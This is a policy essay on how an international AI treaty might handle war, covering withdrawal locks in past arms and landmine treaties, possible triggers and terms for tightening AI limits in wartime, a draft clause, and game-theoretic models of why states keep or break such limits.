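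The Geneva Conventions delay a state's withdrawal if it is at war when it gives notice, while the other four treaties delay it if the state is at war when the notice period ends. If a state gave notice in peacetime and an enemy attacked it five months later, it could still leave the Geneva Conventions on schedule, but it would remain bound by the Ottawa Convention until the war ended.

### Leaving when "supreme interests" are at stake

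Nuclear treaties that include the major powers usually make it easier to leave in a crisis. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. A war, or the fear of one, could easily qualify. The state has to explain the events to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it does not need their agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how states might end or leave an AI treaty, Finke (2026) found similar clauses in several US–Soviet and US–Russian arms treaties.

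North Korea is the only state to have used the withdrawal clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in March 1993 and changed its mind with one day of the notice period left. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it only had to wait out the remaining day. Many states still do not recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 anyway.

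The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. It gave six months' notice in December 2001, while its forces were fighting in Afghanistan, and they were still there when the notice period ended. A rule like the Ottawa convention's would have kept the United States in the treaty, even though the war had nothing to do with Russian missiles. A country that fights as often as the United States might be unable to leave such a treaty for decades, so it has a good reason not to sign one.

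### Five states leave the landmine ban

The Ottawa convention bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". Russia never joined, and it has used these mines on a large scale in Ukraine. In 2025 five of Russia's neighbours decided they wanted the mines back and gave notice that they would leave the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025). None of them was at war when its six-month notice period ended, so the rule that delays withdrawal during an armed conflict did not apply. The Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026.

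Abramson (2026) reported in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that no humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again. The withdrawals were legal, but the final report of the parties' annual meeting in December 2025 expressed "regret" and called them a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought this was too weak.

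Delval and Rogers (2026) argue in *Legality and Reality*, a brief for an Estonian think tank, that the five states left while they still lawfully could, after seeing that Ukraine could not. If so, the rule against leaving during a war led them to leave earlier. A government that expects to be unable to leave once a war begins has a reason to leave while it is still at peace, and it is then free of the treaty even if the war never comes.

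The governments gave other reasons. In its notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), Poland wrote that an enemy could exploit the "military asymmetry" between a country that had given up mines and one that had not, and did not mention the lock on wartime withdrawal. In the Finnish Parliament's debate, one member argued for leaving at once because an army has to prepare and train in peacetime. That argument would hold even without the lock, since a country needs to buy mines and teach soldiers to lay them before an invasion. The lock probably made leaving more urgent, but these states might well have left in 2025 without it.

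### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine joined the convention in 2006, and fighting with Russia and Russian-backed forces began in 2014. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, the convention's rule against leaving during a war had applied to Ukraine for eight years.

On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on leaving the convention. Ukraine could not withdraw, so its government decided to suspend the treaty until the war ended. Parliament approved this on 15 July, when 299 of the 334 members present voted in favour, and it took effect two days later. The notice of suspension, reproduced in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), is one sentence long and cites only the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets general rules for treaties.

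Article 62 of the Vienna Convention sometimes lets a state withdraw from or suspend a treaty after a "fundamental change of circumstances". Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, set out Ukraine's argument in the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). They concede that an ordinary war would not be enough, because the landmine ban was meant to apply during wars. But Ukraine's government also points to the failure of the Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia promised in 1994 not to attack Ukraine, and to what it describes as Russia's intention to destroy the Ukrainian nation. It argues that nobody could have foreseen these circumstances when Ukraine joined the landmine ban.

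Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) rejects this reasoning because Ukraine, though it may not have expected this particular war, agreed to a ban that applies in every war, whoever starts it. It adds that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention excludes the effects of an outbreak of hostilities from the convention's rules, so Ukraine cannot use Article 62 for this purpose.

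Robert Kolb, a professor of international law at the University of Geneva, is less certain. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), he writes that the war could arguably count as a fundamental change, although no international tribunal has accepted such a claim since the Vienna Convention came into force. Even then, Ukraine would have to follow a procedure that gives the other parties a chance to object. Kolb also thinks the right to withdraw may include a right to suspend, since suspension is the milder step. But in that case, the rule that delays withdrawal until the war ends would delay suspension too, and by then Ukraine would no longer need it.

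Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the states that formally objected to Ukraine's claim to have suspended the Ottawa Treaty, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. The December meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, concluded that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". But the meeting is not a court and cannot punish anyone. A year later, on 3 December 2026, Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* reported that 162 members remained and that Ukraine still claimed to have suspended the treaty.

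It is harder to tell whether the lock restrained Ukraine before 2025. Zavorotko and Plotnikov report that Ukraine cut its stockpile from 5.6 million mines in 2015 to 3.4 million in 2020, while it was already fighting in the east. It should have destroyed all of them by 2010, so it was complying late, but it did so during a war. But in 2024 the United States sent Ukraine mines of a banned type, and the United Nations reported that the campaigners who monitor the treaty had found signs that Ukraine used new mines in 2024 and 2025. Ukraine therefore seems to have started breaking the ban before it claimed the right to do so.

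### Russia and New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, let either side leave on three months' notice by citing its supreme interests. In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty rather than withdrawing from it. Finke notes that Russia accused the United States of breaking the treaty. The treaty had no suspension clause, and the United States called the move legally invalid.

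Russia said it would stay under New START's cap of 1,550 deployed warheads, but it stopped sending data on its nuclear forces and continued to refuse inspections, so the United States could no longer check the cap in the way the treaty required. Russia had in effect left the treaty, although it may have kept to the cap. Inspections had still not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

A lock would have made little difference, because Russia did not use its lawful right to withdraw. Suspension was quicker and may have looked less drastic. The drafters of an AI treaty should therefore expect states to claim a right to suspend it, with or without a lock, and should state whether that right exists. The parties to the Ottawa convention formally settled that question only after Ukraine had acted.

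### How much notice should an AI treaty require?

Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from a treaty that caps the compute used to train AI. Finke bases this on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The fastest planned for a gigawatt site, which would use about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, is twelve months. With four months' notice, the treaty's members could be free of the cap by the time the outside country was ready to train. This notice period would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements that Finke cites.

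Finke's proposal would let a state leave the treaty because of extraordinary events and has no rule against leaving during a war, so a state could cite the war as its reason for leaving.

The four-month notice period protects members against a country outside the treaty, but it may be too short to protect them against a member that leaves. Unless the treaty also limits data centres and chips, the leaving state can spend those months acquiring them and start training the day its withdrawal takes effect. Under the efficiency assumptions in MIRI's draft treaty, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could do 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's ceiling, in about twelve days. So if the leaving state already had the chips, other countries would get little warning beyond the notice period.

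The length of the notice period also affects how often a lock would apply. American officials began warning publicly about Russian troops near Ukraine in November 2021, less than four months before the invasion. A government that saw a war coming four months ahead could still leave in time under Finke's terms, but not if the notice period were a year.

An attacker has the advantage of choosing when the war starts. Suppose the treaty between A and B requires four months' notice and has a lock like the Ottawa convention's. A gives notice on 1 January, and B responds by giving its own notice on 15 January. A's withdrawal takes effect on 1 May, and it attacks on 2 May. When B's notice runs out on 15 May, B is at war, so the lock holds it to the training cap until the fighting ends, while A is no longer bound by the cap.

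To avoid this, the treaty could release every member on the day the first one leaves. The Washington Naval Treaty worked this way. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone two years later. Under such a rule, A's rivals would be free of the limits as soon as A was, and they would have the whole notice period to prepare. A would get no head start, so it would have less reason to give notice.

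With that rule in place, a year seems a better starting point than four months. The other members would have time to build data centres of their own, and a government could not easily leave in response to a new crisis. But AI can advance a lot in a year, and a country outside the treaty might overtake its members while they waited. Finke also warns that a state is more likely to break a treaty that leaves it too little freedom. A shorter notice period that applied only when there was an outside rival would partly address these concerns, if members could agree on what counts as evidence of such a rival.

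### What a lock adds if a state can just stop complying

A lock keeps a government legally bound by the treaty, so laying banned mines or training a banned model would still break the law, though the lock cannot physically prevent either. The breach matters mainly if other states are ready to act on it. For example, a state that had lawfully left a treaty like MIRI's draft could argue that it had taken back its consent to enforcement strikes. With a lock, it could not make that argument, and inspectors would keep their legal right to enter its data centres, although a state at war might refuse to let them in.

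However, a lock may keep states from joining at all. Kolb raises this concern about Ukraine, which has to obey a ban that its attacker never accepted. This would be a serious problem for AI, because a treaty without the United States or China would restrict very little. States would more readily accept a lock that applied only while their enemy was also bound, but it would not have stopped Ukraine from leaving, since Russia never joined the treaty.

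The rule against leaving during a war may matter most after the war ends. Ukraine remains a party, and its government says it intends to comply again once the threat has passed. If the war ended, Ukraine would have to give up its mines or give six months' notice that it was leaving, while Poland could go on making them.

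## How would a clause that tightens AI limits in war have to be written?

A tightening clause has to bring in a new limit after fighting has started, whereas a withdrawal lock only has to keep an existing one in force. Drafters of a tightening clause must therefore decide what triggers it, whom it binds, which limits change and when they change back. They can choose freely, because a treaty's own terms about armed conflict override the general rules. But almost every choice gives some state a way to escape the limits or use them against a rival.

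### What should start the clause?

A declaration of war is easy to recognise, but a government can choose not to issue one. Japan invaded China in July 1937 without declaring war, so a state of belligerency "did not technically exist", according to Lumen Learning's history of the period. American law restricted arms sales to countries at war, but President Roosevelt did not invoke it because he wanted China to be able to buy weapons. In May 2026 President Trump told an audience in Florida that he had been advised to call the fighting with Iran a "military operation" instead of a war, to avoid legal problems.

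The factual test of armed conflict closes this loophole, but it covers many situations. The ICRC considers a one-sided attack enough to meet the test. A strike on an armed group inside another country also counts as a conflict with that country, unless its government consented. A May 2024 post on the ICRC's *Humanitarian Law and Policy Blog* counted over 120 armed conflicts involving more than 60 states, nearly a third of the world's countries.

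Under such a clause, the stricter limits would apply to the United States most of the time and to China hardly ever. Since 2011 the United States has bombed Libya, fought the Islamic State, struck militias in Iraq and Syria and the Houthis in Yemen, and gone to war with Iran, while China has not fought a war. It is hard to imagine an American government signing a treaty on those terms.

Drafters could set a higher threshold by counting deaths, for example by having the clause take effect only after 1,000 people have died. But governments hide their losses, and a blockade may kill nobody. The drafters would also have to decide whose deaths count. By early May 2026, the war with Iran had killed 13 American service members and thousands of people in Iran. Counting deaths also takes time, and AI reportedly helped American forces organise 1,000 attacks on the first day of that war.

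Counting days of fighting is simpler, since outsiders can usually see whether two armies are shooting at each other. It would leave out a single raid or an exchange of fire at a border post. Drafters would need to add invasions and blockades, because a country can occupy or cut off another without a fight. The UN International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011) support including both for the same reason.

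None of these triggers works well for proxy wars. Under the ICRC's test, a state is a party to a conflict if it both equips and finances an armed group and helps to plan the group's military operations. Selling or giving weapons is not enough. So a state could supply one side with AI-guided drones for years and learn from how they perform without becoming a party to the conflict. A state that does help with the planning will try to hide it.

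Cyber operations are harder still, because the law is unsettled on attacks that only disable computers, and the victim may need months to prove who was responsible. If such attacks triggered the clause, states that constantly break into one another's networks would keep arguing about whether they were at war. If such attacks didn't trigger it, a state could shut down a rival's data centres without facing stricter limits itself.

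### Who decides that a war has begun?

A government at war that applies the trigger itself can read it narrowly, as US presidents have done with the War Powers Resolution of 1973. The resolution gives a president 60 days to end "hostilities" that Congress has not authorised. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* explains that Congress chose that word because it was broader than "armed conflict" and could cover a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. Since 1975, presidents have usually preferred a reading that requires an active exchange of fire.

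For the war with Iran, the 60 days ran out on 1 May 2026. That day Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated", because a ceasefire had begun on 7 April. The US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports and had fired on and disabled an Iranian ship on 19 April. On 7 May the United States bombed the port of Qeshm and the city of Bandar Abbas. An American official did not regard this as restarting the war, according to Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026). Trump notified Congress that hostilities had resumed on 7 July. His administration took this to start a new 60-day period, according to Zengerle's *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026).

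Earlier presidents did this too. Ronald Reagan's administration treated at least ten months of clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988 as a series of separate incidents, each with its own clock. Barack Obama's administration argued in 2011 that bombing Libya no longer amounted to hostilities. Still, Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, thinks the law has some use. Presidents have also adjusted the pace and scope of their operations so that they could claim to be complying. A belligerent that decided for itself whether an AI treaty's stricter limits applied might likewise fight a little differently, but it would rarely decide that they did.

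The UN Security Council is an obvious alternative, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto its decisions. A neutral state can act faster, as Turkey did when it closed its straits to Russian warships in 2022, though it may also take sides. In 1936 Congress let Roosevelt decide when an arms embargo should begin, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Primary Sources from the Interwar Neutrality Debate*, and the following year he left China free to buy arms.

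A panel drawn from several states outside the fighting would be harder to capture. It should have a short deadline, and the stricter limits should begin automatically if the panel misses it, so that a belligerent's friends on the panel could not protect it just by stalling. The 1974 oil-sharing agreement has a similar default.

### A and B fight while C stays out

Suppose A, B and a third state, C, belong to a treaty that caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP in peacetime and 10^23 in war. A and B go to war, and C, A's rival, stays out.

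If the clause binds only belligerents, C gains a lead. Suppose all three have already trained models at the peacetime ceiling, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A's new models, trained with a tenth of the compute, will be worse than its old ones until algorithms become ten times as efficient. That takes about 2.1 years, because efficiency triples each year and 3 to the power of 2.1 is roughly 10. Until then, A's best model is one it trained before the war, while C's models keep improving. A therefore falls further behind C for as long as the war lasts, up to about two years.

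Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If A started the war with that lead over C, C would catch up in seven months. C would then have a good reason to prolong the war, and it could do so by sending B weapons, without becoming a belligerent. The effect would be smaller under a treaty that also restricted research on algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose, because C would improve more slowly too.

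Tightening the limits for every member removes C's advantage. But then a border war between A and B would lower the training ceiling for the whole world, including states that had tried to prevent the war. More than 120 armed conflicts are under way, so the lower ceiling would apply almost all the time unless the trigger were much narrower than the factual test.

As a compromise, the treaty could list the major AI powers and tighten the ceiling for all of them when any two are at war with each other. If all three states were on the list, C would gain no lead, and small wars elsewhere would not change the ceiling. But the clause would not have applied in Ukraine, Gaza or Iran, where armies have used the most AI. It would apply only in a war between states such as the United States and China, when each side would have the most to gain by breaking it.

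### Could a state start a war to limit its rival?

Suppose C is far ahead in AI and A has never trained a model above 10^23 FLOP. The wartime ceiling would hold C back without affecting A. If the clause bound every member, A could trigger it by starting a conflict with B. If it bound only belligerents, A could launch a small raid on C, since a one-sided attack makes both states parties to a conflict. A could also secretly direct an armed group inside C. Once the fighting became serious enough, C would be in an armed conflict and subject to the lower ceiling, but A would not be bound by it until someone proved its involvement.

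Finke raises a similar worry about treaties that relax their limits only after a period without AI accidents, because a state that wanted to keep the limits could cause accidents on purpose. Starting a war to slow a competitor would harm a state far more than causing an accident, and few governments would do it for that reason alone. But a raid takes few resources, and a government that already wanted to attack would also gain a limit on its rival. This is an argument for requiring several days of fighting before the limits tighten, even though that would delay the tighter limits in a real war.

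The treaty could instead exempt the victim of aggression. The International Law Commission proposes a related rule, under which an aggressor may not suspend or leave a treaty because of the war it started if it would benefit from doing so. But someone has to identify the aggressor, and the Commission leaves that mainly to the Security Council, accepting that the question stays "in limbo" until the Council decides. In the meantime, A and B would each claim to be the victim, and both might ignore the limits. Humanitarian law avoids this problem by applying equally to both sides, whoever started the war.

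Tightening a limit is safer when it gives a rival little advantage. Requiring longer tests of targeting software, for example, does not slow C's research, and it matters little to a state that is not fighting.

### Which limits should tighten?

| Limit | Possible wartime version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Longer tests, or no waivers | Armies update their software faster than they can retest it |
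| Autonomous weapons | No use against people in towns and cities | Outsiders can rarely tell whether a person chose the target |
| Training compute | Ceiling falls from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP | States that the clause does not bind gain a lead |
| Reporting | Reports on smaller training runs | The reports might help an enemy choose what to bomb |
| Research | Wider ban on work that improves algorithms | Wartime secrecy hides research that is already hard to monitor |

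A treaty could keep armies from rushing tests in wartime by banning waivers. This is more realistic than requiring longer or repeated tests, since an army would only have to finish the tests it had already agreed to. Few armies under attack would wait nine months when they used to wait six. A duty to repeat the full tests after every update would have grounded many of Ukraine's drones, whose makers keep retraining the software. The treaty could also require data recorders on AI weapons, like the ones that revealed the Patriot's clock error in 1991.

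Lowering the reporting threshold would be easy for governments, but it could catch a lot of harmless work. Sixteen H100 chips take about a week to reach the 10^22 FLOP threshold in MIRI's draft, but they would reach 10^21 in about 17 hours.

The case for lowering the training ceiling is weaker, since a war over Taiwan might slow large runs anyway and an attacker could finish its own runs before invading. The drafters would also have to decide what happens to runs already in progress. Suppose A has used 6 × 10^23 FLOP on a model when the war begins. Making A stop would waste months of work, but letting it finish would give an aggressor a reason to start its biggest runs just before it attacks.

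War seems more likely to push governments into using models that companies are holding back as unsafe. A clause could forbid armed forces to use any model that has not passed the treaty's safety tests. The ban should depend on the test results rather than the company's decision, because a government could pressure a company into declaring its model safe.

### When should the limits return to normal?

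Wars often end less clearly than they begin. The ICRC considers a conflict between states over only when military operations have generally ended and nobody can reasonably expect them to resume. By that standard, the ceasefire of April 2026 did not end the war between the United States and Iran, even though Trump told Congress the war was over. The standard could also keep wartime limits in place for a very long time. An armistice stopped the fighting in Korea in 1953, but North and South Korea still have no peace treaty.

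A fixed waiting period would be clearer. The stricter limits could end after 90 days without fighting or a blockade, and any new attack would restart the count. A government then couldn't escape the limits by announcing a ceasefire while its navy kept stopping ships.

If the end date is known, developers can prepare for it and surge ahead as soon as the limit lifts, as Finke points out for AI treaties in general. This matters little for a ban on waivers, but a treaty that did lower the training ceiling should raise it again in steps, perhaps to 3 × 10^23 FLOP for the first few months and then to 10^24. The drafters should also state that a model trained in breach of the wartime ceiling remains unlawful when peace returns. Otherwise a state could break the limit and keep the model.

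### Does the right of self-defence override such a clause?

Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises an "inherent right" of self-defence. A government under attack might argue that no treaty can take away the weapons it needs to survive. The International Law Commission's articles give this argument some support, since they let a state suspend a treaty to the extent that the treaty is incompatible with the state's self-defence.

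But the Commission adds that this right does not prevail over provisions "designed to apply in armed conflict", and gives the Geneva Conventions as an example. A tightening clause would be such a provision, because it has no other purpose. States have also lawfully given up weapons that they might want for self-defence. For example, a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not use nerve gas even against an enemy that has attacked it with nerve gas.

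A defence ministry's lawyers could still argue that a limit on AI is arms control and has little in common with the Geneva Conventions. The Commission listed twelve kinds of treaty that probably continue in war, but the list does not name arms control, and the Commission's articles are not a binding treaty. The clause's drafters can avoid most of this dispute by writing that the limits apply even to a state acting in self-defence. Persuading governments to agree to that sentence will be harder, since each will imagine itself as the victim of an attack.

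### A possible draft

The most defensible clause would be fairly narrow:

1. The clause applies when the forces of two states have fought on seven days within any thirty, or when one state has invaded or blockaded another. Nobody has to declare war, and a ceasefire does not reset the count.
2. A state that helps plan an armed group's operations counts as fighting, but one that only supplies weapons or money does not. A cyber attack counts if it causes the kind of physical damage that bombs do.
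3. A panel of member states outside the fighting decides within seven days whether the clause applies. If it does not decide in time, the clause applies automatically.
4. Belligerents may not waive any test that the treaty requires, or use autonomous weapons against people in towns and cities. Their armed forces may not use an AI model that has not passed its safety tests.
5. Belligerents must record how their AI weapons perform and report serious failures to the treaty's technical body.
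6. The training ceiling stays at its peacetime level for every member, but nobody may give a belligerent special permission to exceed it.
7. These rules also apply to a state acting in self-defence, and end after 90 days without fighting or a blockade.

This draft gives C almost no advantage in research, because A and B can still train models up to the same ceiling. It would have applied to the United States during the war with Iran but not after an isolated strike on a militia.

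The draft clause would have applied late to the bombing of Iran, though, which began on 28 February, because the panel could have taken until 13 March to decide. Israel's use of Lavender against Hamas would probably fall outside the clause, because the draft leaves out wars between a state and an armed group. Including those wars would bind some governments to the tighter limits for decades. The draft also doesn't cover a state that disables a rival's data centres without physical damage, or a government at peace that tells its officials to accept risk "as if we were at war".

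A clause that tightens limits in war is hardest on a member whose enemy never joined the treaty. In the original example, A would have to complete the other four months of tests before using its drones. If B had stayed out of the treaty, it could send up its own untested swarm in the meantime. The drafters could exempt A from the testing rule whenever its enemy was not a member, but then A could send the drones that attacked the decoy ambulance to the front.

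## Why would a state keep a promise when breaking it pays most?

No court or police force can make a great power obey a treaty. If A and B keep an AI limit while they are at war with each other, it will mostly be because each expects to lose more than it would gain by breaking it. One of the main findings of economists and political scientists who study such self-enforcing agreements is that when the temptation to cheat rises, the parties usually have to loosen an agreement to keep it from collapsing. That is a problem for clauses that tighten limits in wartime. AI could be an exception if both sides fear the technology enough, or if somebody can still punish the side that cheats.

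### A test for keeping a promise

Suppose A and B decide once a year whether to keep the limit. If A breaks it while B complies, A makes a one-time gain, G. B then stops complying too, so from the next year on A loses the benefit of mutual restraint, worth C a year. A cares less about later years than about this one, so it multiplies each loss by δ, a number between 0 and 1, for every year it has to wait. The losses add up to δC + δ²C + δ³C and so on, which comes to δC/(1 − δ). A therefore keeps the limit if

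G ≤ δC/(1 − δ).

Suppose δ is 0.9, C is 2 and G is 10 in peacetime. The right-hand side is 18, so A complies. In a war, an advantage in AI is worth more, and G might rise to 30. A government that may not survive the war also has less reason to care about the future. If A sees one chance in nine that it will fall within the year, its δ drops from 0.9 to 0.8. The right-hand side is then 8, so A breaks the limit. Either change alone would have been enough, since 30 is more than 18 and the peacetime gain of 10 is more than 8.

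A tightening clause makes this worse, because a lower limit leaves more to gain by cheating. If the clause raises G from 30 to 36, A's net gain from cheating rises from 22 to 28.

| Situation | Gain from breaking the limit | Loss from breaking it | Does the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 10 | 18 | Yes |
| War, same limit | 30 | 8 | No |
| War, tighter limit | 36 | 8 | No |
| War, tighter limit, both sides fear a shared catastrophe (C = 10) | 36 | 40 | Yes |
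| War, tighter limit, physical obstacles to cheating | 6 | 8 | Yes |

The last two rows show how a tighter limit could survive. If A and B both think that an AI race might destroy them, avoiding it is worth far more to each. A shortage of chips, for example, might also leave a cheat with so little to gain that the limit would hold even without that fear.

### Price-fixing and tariffs

Companies that fix prices can't ask a court to enforce their deal either. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) models such a cartel when demand rises and falls. Suppose four companies each earn 10 a year at the fixed price. If one slightly undercuts the others, it wins nearly all the customers and earns almost 40, a gain of nearly 30. The others then cut their prices to cost permanently, which wipes out the cheat's future profits. If those profits are worth 45,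 no company cheats, because it would lose more than it gained.

In a boom, each company could earn 20 at the best cartel price, and a company that cheated would gain 60. But being punished would still cost it only 45, because that loss depends on average demand in later years. To prevent cheating, the cartel therefore has to demand less restraint from its members during the boom, lowering its price until each company earns 15 and a cheat gains no more than 45.

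In support, Rotemberg and Saloner cite price wars among railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, which broke out when demand was high. But *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. It did find that prices in industries with high profit margins tended to move against the business cycle more than prices in other industries, as the theory predicts.

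*A Theory of Managed Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1990) applies the same reasoning to governments. A country that suddenly raises a tariff takes money from its trading partner, and the more they trade, the more it takes. If trade surges, that gain may exceed what the country would lose in a tariff war. The two governments can avoid the war by letting tariffs rise for a while, which reduces trade and therefore the temptation to cheat. They can keep tariffs lower if they care more about the future or can threaten a harsher punishment, such as ending trade altogether.

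The equivalent for AI would be a limit that loosens in war. A and B might each let the other skip two of the six months of tests, so that neither has enough reason to abandon the treaty. But while a cartel that lowers its price only loses some profit, loosening a limit on dangerous AI may allow the disaster the treaty was meant to prevent.

Bagwell and Staiger also assume that a surge in trade this year does not make one more likely next year, but a country at war this month will probably be at war next month. If a long war made an AI race more dangerous, the benefit of restraint would rise along with the temptation to break the treaty, and the limit might not have to loosen as much.

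### Escape clauses

Trade treaties usually have escape clauses, which let a government temporarily suspend a promise without breaking the treaty. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain why governments want them. A government that signs a trade deal doesn't know how much pressure its own industries will put on it in five years. If it can't lawfully give in to a burst of pressure, it may have to abandon the whole deal, or it may never sign.

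An escape clause needs to place a burden on the country that uses it. Under the postwar trade rules, that country had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept equivalent retaliation. Governments use the clause all the time if the burden is too light and leave the treaty if it is too heavy. The naval treaty that Britain suspended in 1939 imposed almost no burden, since a government at war only had to give notice.

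Setting the right fee for exceeding an AI treaty's limit would be difficult. In the example, A would lose restraint worth 8 by breaking the limit in wartime, so it would pay up to 8 for permission to exceed it. In peacetime the same permission would be worth 10. Any fee low enough to keep A in the treaty during a war would therefore let A pay to exceed the limit in peacetime. The clause would have to be available only in war, and the drafters would again have to decide when a war has begun.

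Rosendorff and Milner note that the American–Soviet agreements to limit strategic arms had no such clause. One likely reason is that an arms build-up is harder to reverse than a tariff. A government can lift a tariff after a year, but it would struggle to prove that it had deleted every copy of a model it trained during a temporary exemption.

Human rights treaties show another use for a lawful exit. In *Emergency and Escape*, Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss studied governments that suspended some of their treaty duties during emergencies between 1976 and 2007. They argue that a formal suspension gives a government time and signals to voters and courts that the departure is temporary. Drafters of an AI treaty might similarly prefer open suspension to secret cheating.

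A tightening clause does the opposite of an escape clause, since it makes a promise stricter in a crisis instead of relaxing it. If governments want escape clauses because they cannot foresee the future, the same uncertainty should make them wary of tightening clauses.

### When nobody can punish the cheat

The compliance test assumes that A will still face B after cheating, which may be false. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. How long they expect to live in the same town makes no difference, because whoever is shot first will be dead and unable to retaliate.

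Military AI might create the same problem. If A's secret project had an even chance of winning the war outright, A would need to count only half of the later losses from breaking the limit. Even in peacetime, those losses would fall from 18 to 9, and A would cheat to gain 10.

Fearon calls this a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to fighting but at least one will have a reason to break it. His model of preventive war shows how this can lead to an attack. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1 a year, or 10 in total with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, and that a war would cause B losses worth 2. B has a 60 percent chance of winning now, but A's new weapons will cut that to 30 percent from next year on.

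- If B attacks now, it can expect 60 percent of 10, minus 2, which is 4.
- If B waits, A can give it everything for the first year, worth 1. After that A can push B down to what it would get by fighting then, which is 30 percent of 10, minus 2, or 1. That is worth 0.9 today, so waiting brings B at most 1.9.

B attacks, although both sides would do better with a peaceful split that gave B 4.5 of the 10. Even if B understands A's motives perfectly, it may not trust A to keep to that split once A is stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, argues that this logic creates a serious risk of war shortly before one state builds superintelligence.

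Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war that look different. If so, states would also find it easier to keep an AI limit that holds advantages small and makes them slow to build. Fearon adds that a rising state may want to limit how much strength it gains to avoid being attacked. That gives the leader in AI a reason to accept a limit before a war, though the reason is weaker once its rival has attacked.

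AI may not be as decisive as a shot in the back. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Fearon himself doubts that AI will let a country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could test such an attack properly beforehand, and the defender could use decoys or change how it delivers its weapons. If he is right, the victim of cheating would survive to retaliate. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks AI will win the war may still break the limit.

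War also removes milder punishments. In peacetime, B could answer a breach by raising tariffs or closing its ports to A. Bagwell and Staiger point out that governments can link issues this way, so that cooperation on an easy issue supports cooperation on one where they are tempted to cheat. Once A and B are at war, most of that cooperation has stopped. B can still escalate, for example by attacking targets it has so far spared, but that may hurt B as well.

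### If both sides fear the race

Shared danger is the best reason for a state to keep the promise, because it can make mutual restraint valuable even to enemies. With δ at 0.8, the flat limit holds in war if C is at least 7.5, and the tighter limit holds if C is at least 9. Suppose fear of AI puts C at 8. The flat limit would then survive the war, but if a clause tightened it, A would break it. Tightening is safe only if fear is strong enough to outweigh the extra temptation, or if the lower limit prevents so much danger that C rises too.

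Fear can also reduce G. Building a system secretly is less attractive to A if A thinks it might lose control of that system. In one of the RAND essays, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that neither the United States nor China wants the other to lose control of its AI, and that both should want to protect the best models from theft. But he also expects both to cut corners, because each gains by being first.

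It is hard to tell how much governments fear the race. Hegseth's order to treat delay as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment" does not suggest a C as high as 10. Each government also has to know that the other is afraid. If A fears a catastrophe but thinks B does not, A will expect B to break the limit and will see little benefit in being the only one to keep it.

Sarah Kreps, another contributor, doubts that slowing down is safer. She thinks that the greatest danger is a long period in which states don't know what their rivals can do, and that a faster race might be more stable if governments could watch each other's progress. But she assumes moderate openness, and states at war would probably be much less open.

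Shared danger gives a state no reason to keep most limits on drones. A's generals may worry that their swarm will attack ambulances, but they don't think it will destroy A. The argument from catastrophe therefore applies best to limits on training frontier models, which are also the limits with the weakest case for tightening in wartime.

### Reciprocity and allies

For drones, A's best reason to comply may be that B will otherwise skip its own tests and send a worse swarm back. How well this threat works depends on how quickly B can respond. The wartime example gave A a year to profit from cheating. If the gain of 30 builds up evenly over the year and B responds after a month, A gains only 2.5. The future restraint it loses is still worth about 9, so both the limit and the tighter one would hold. But many gains from AI don't build up evenly. A's whole swarm could reach the front on the first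 day, before B noticed.

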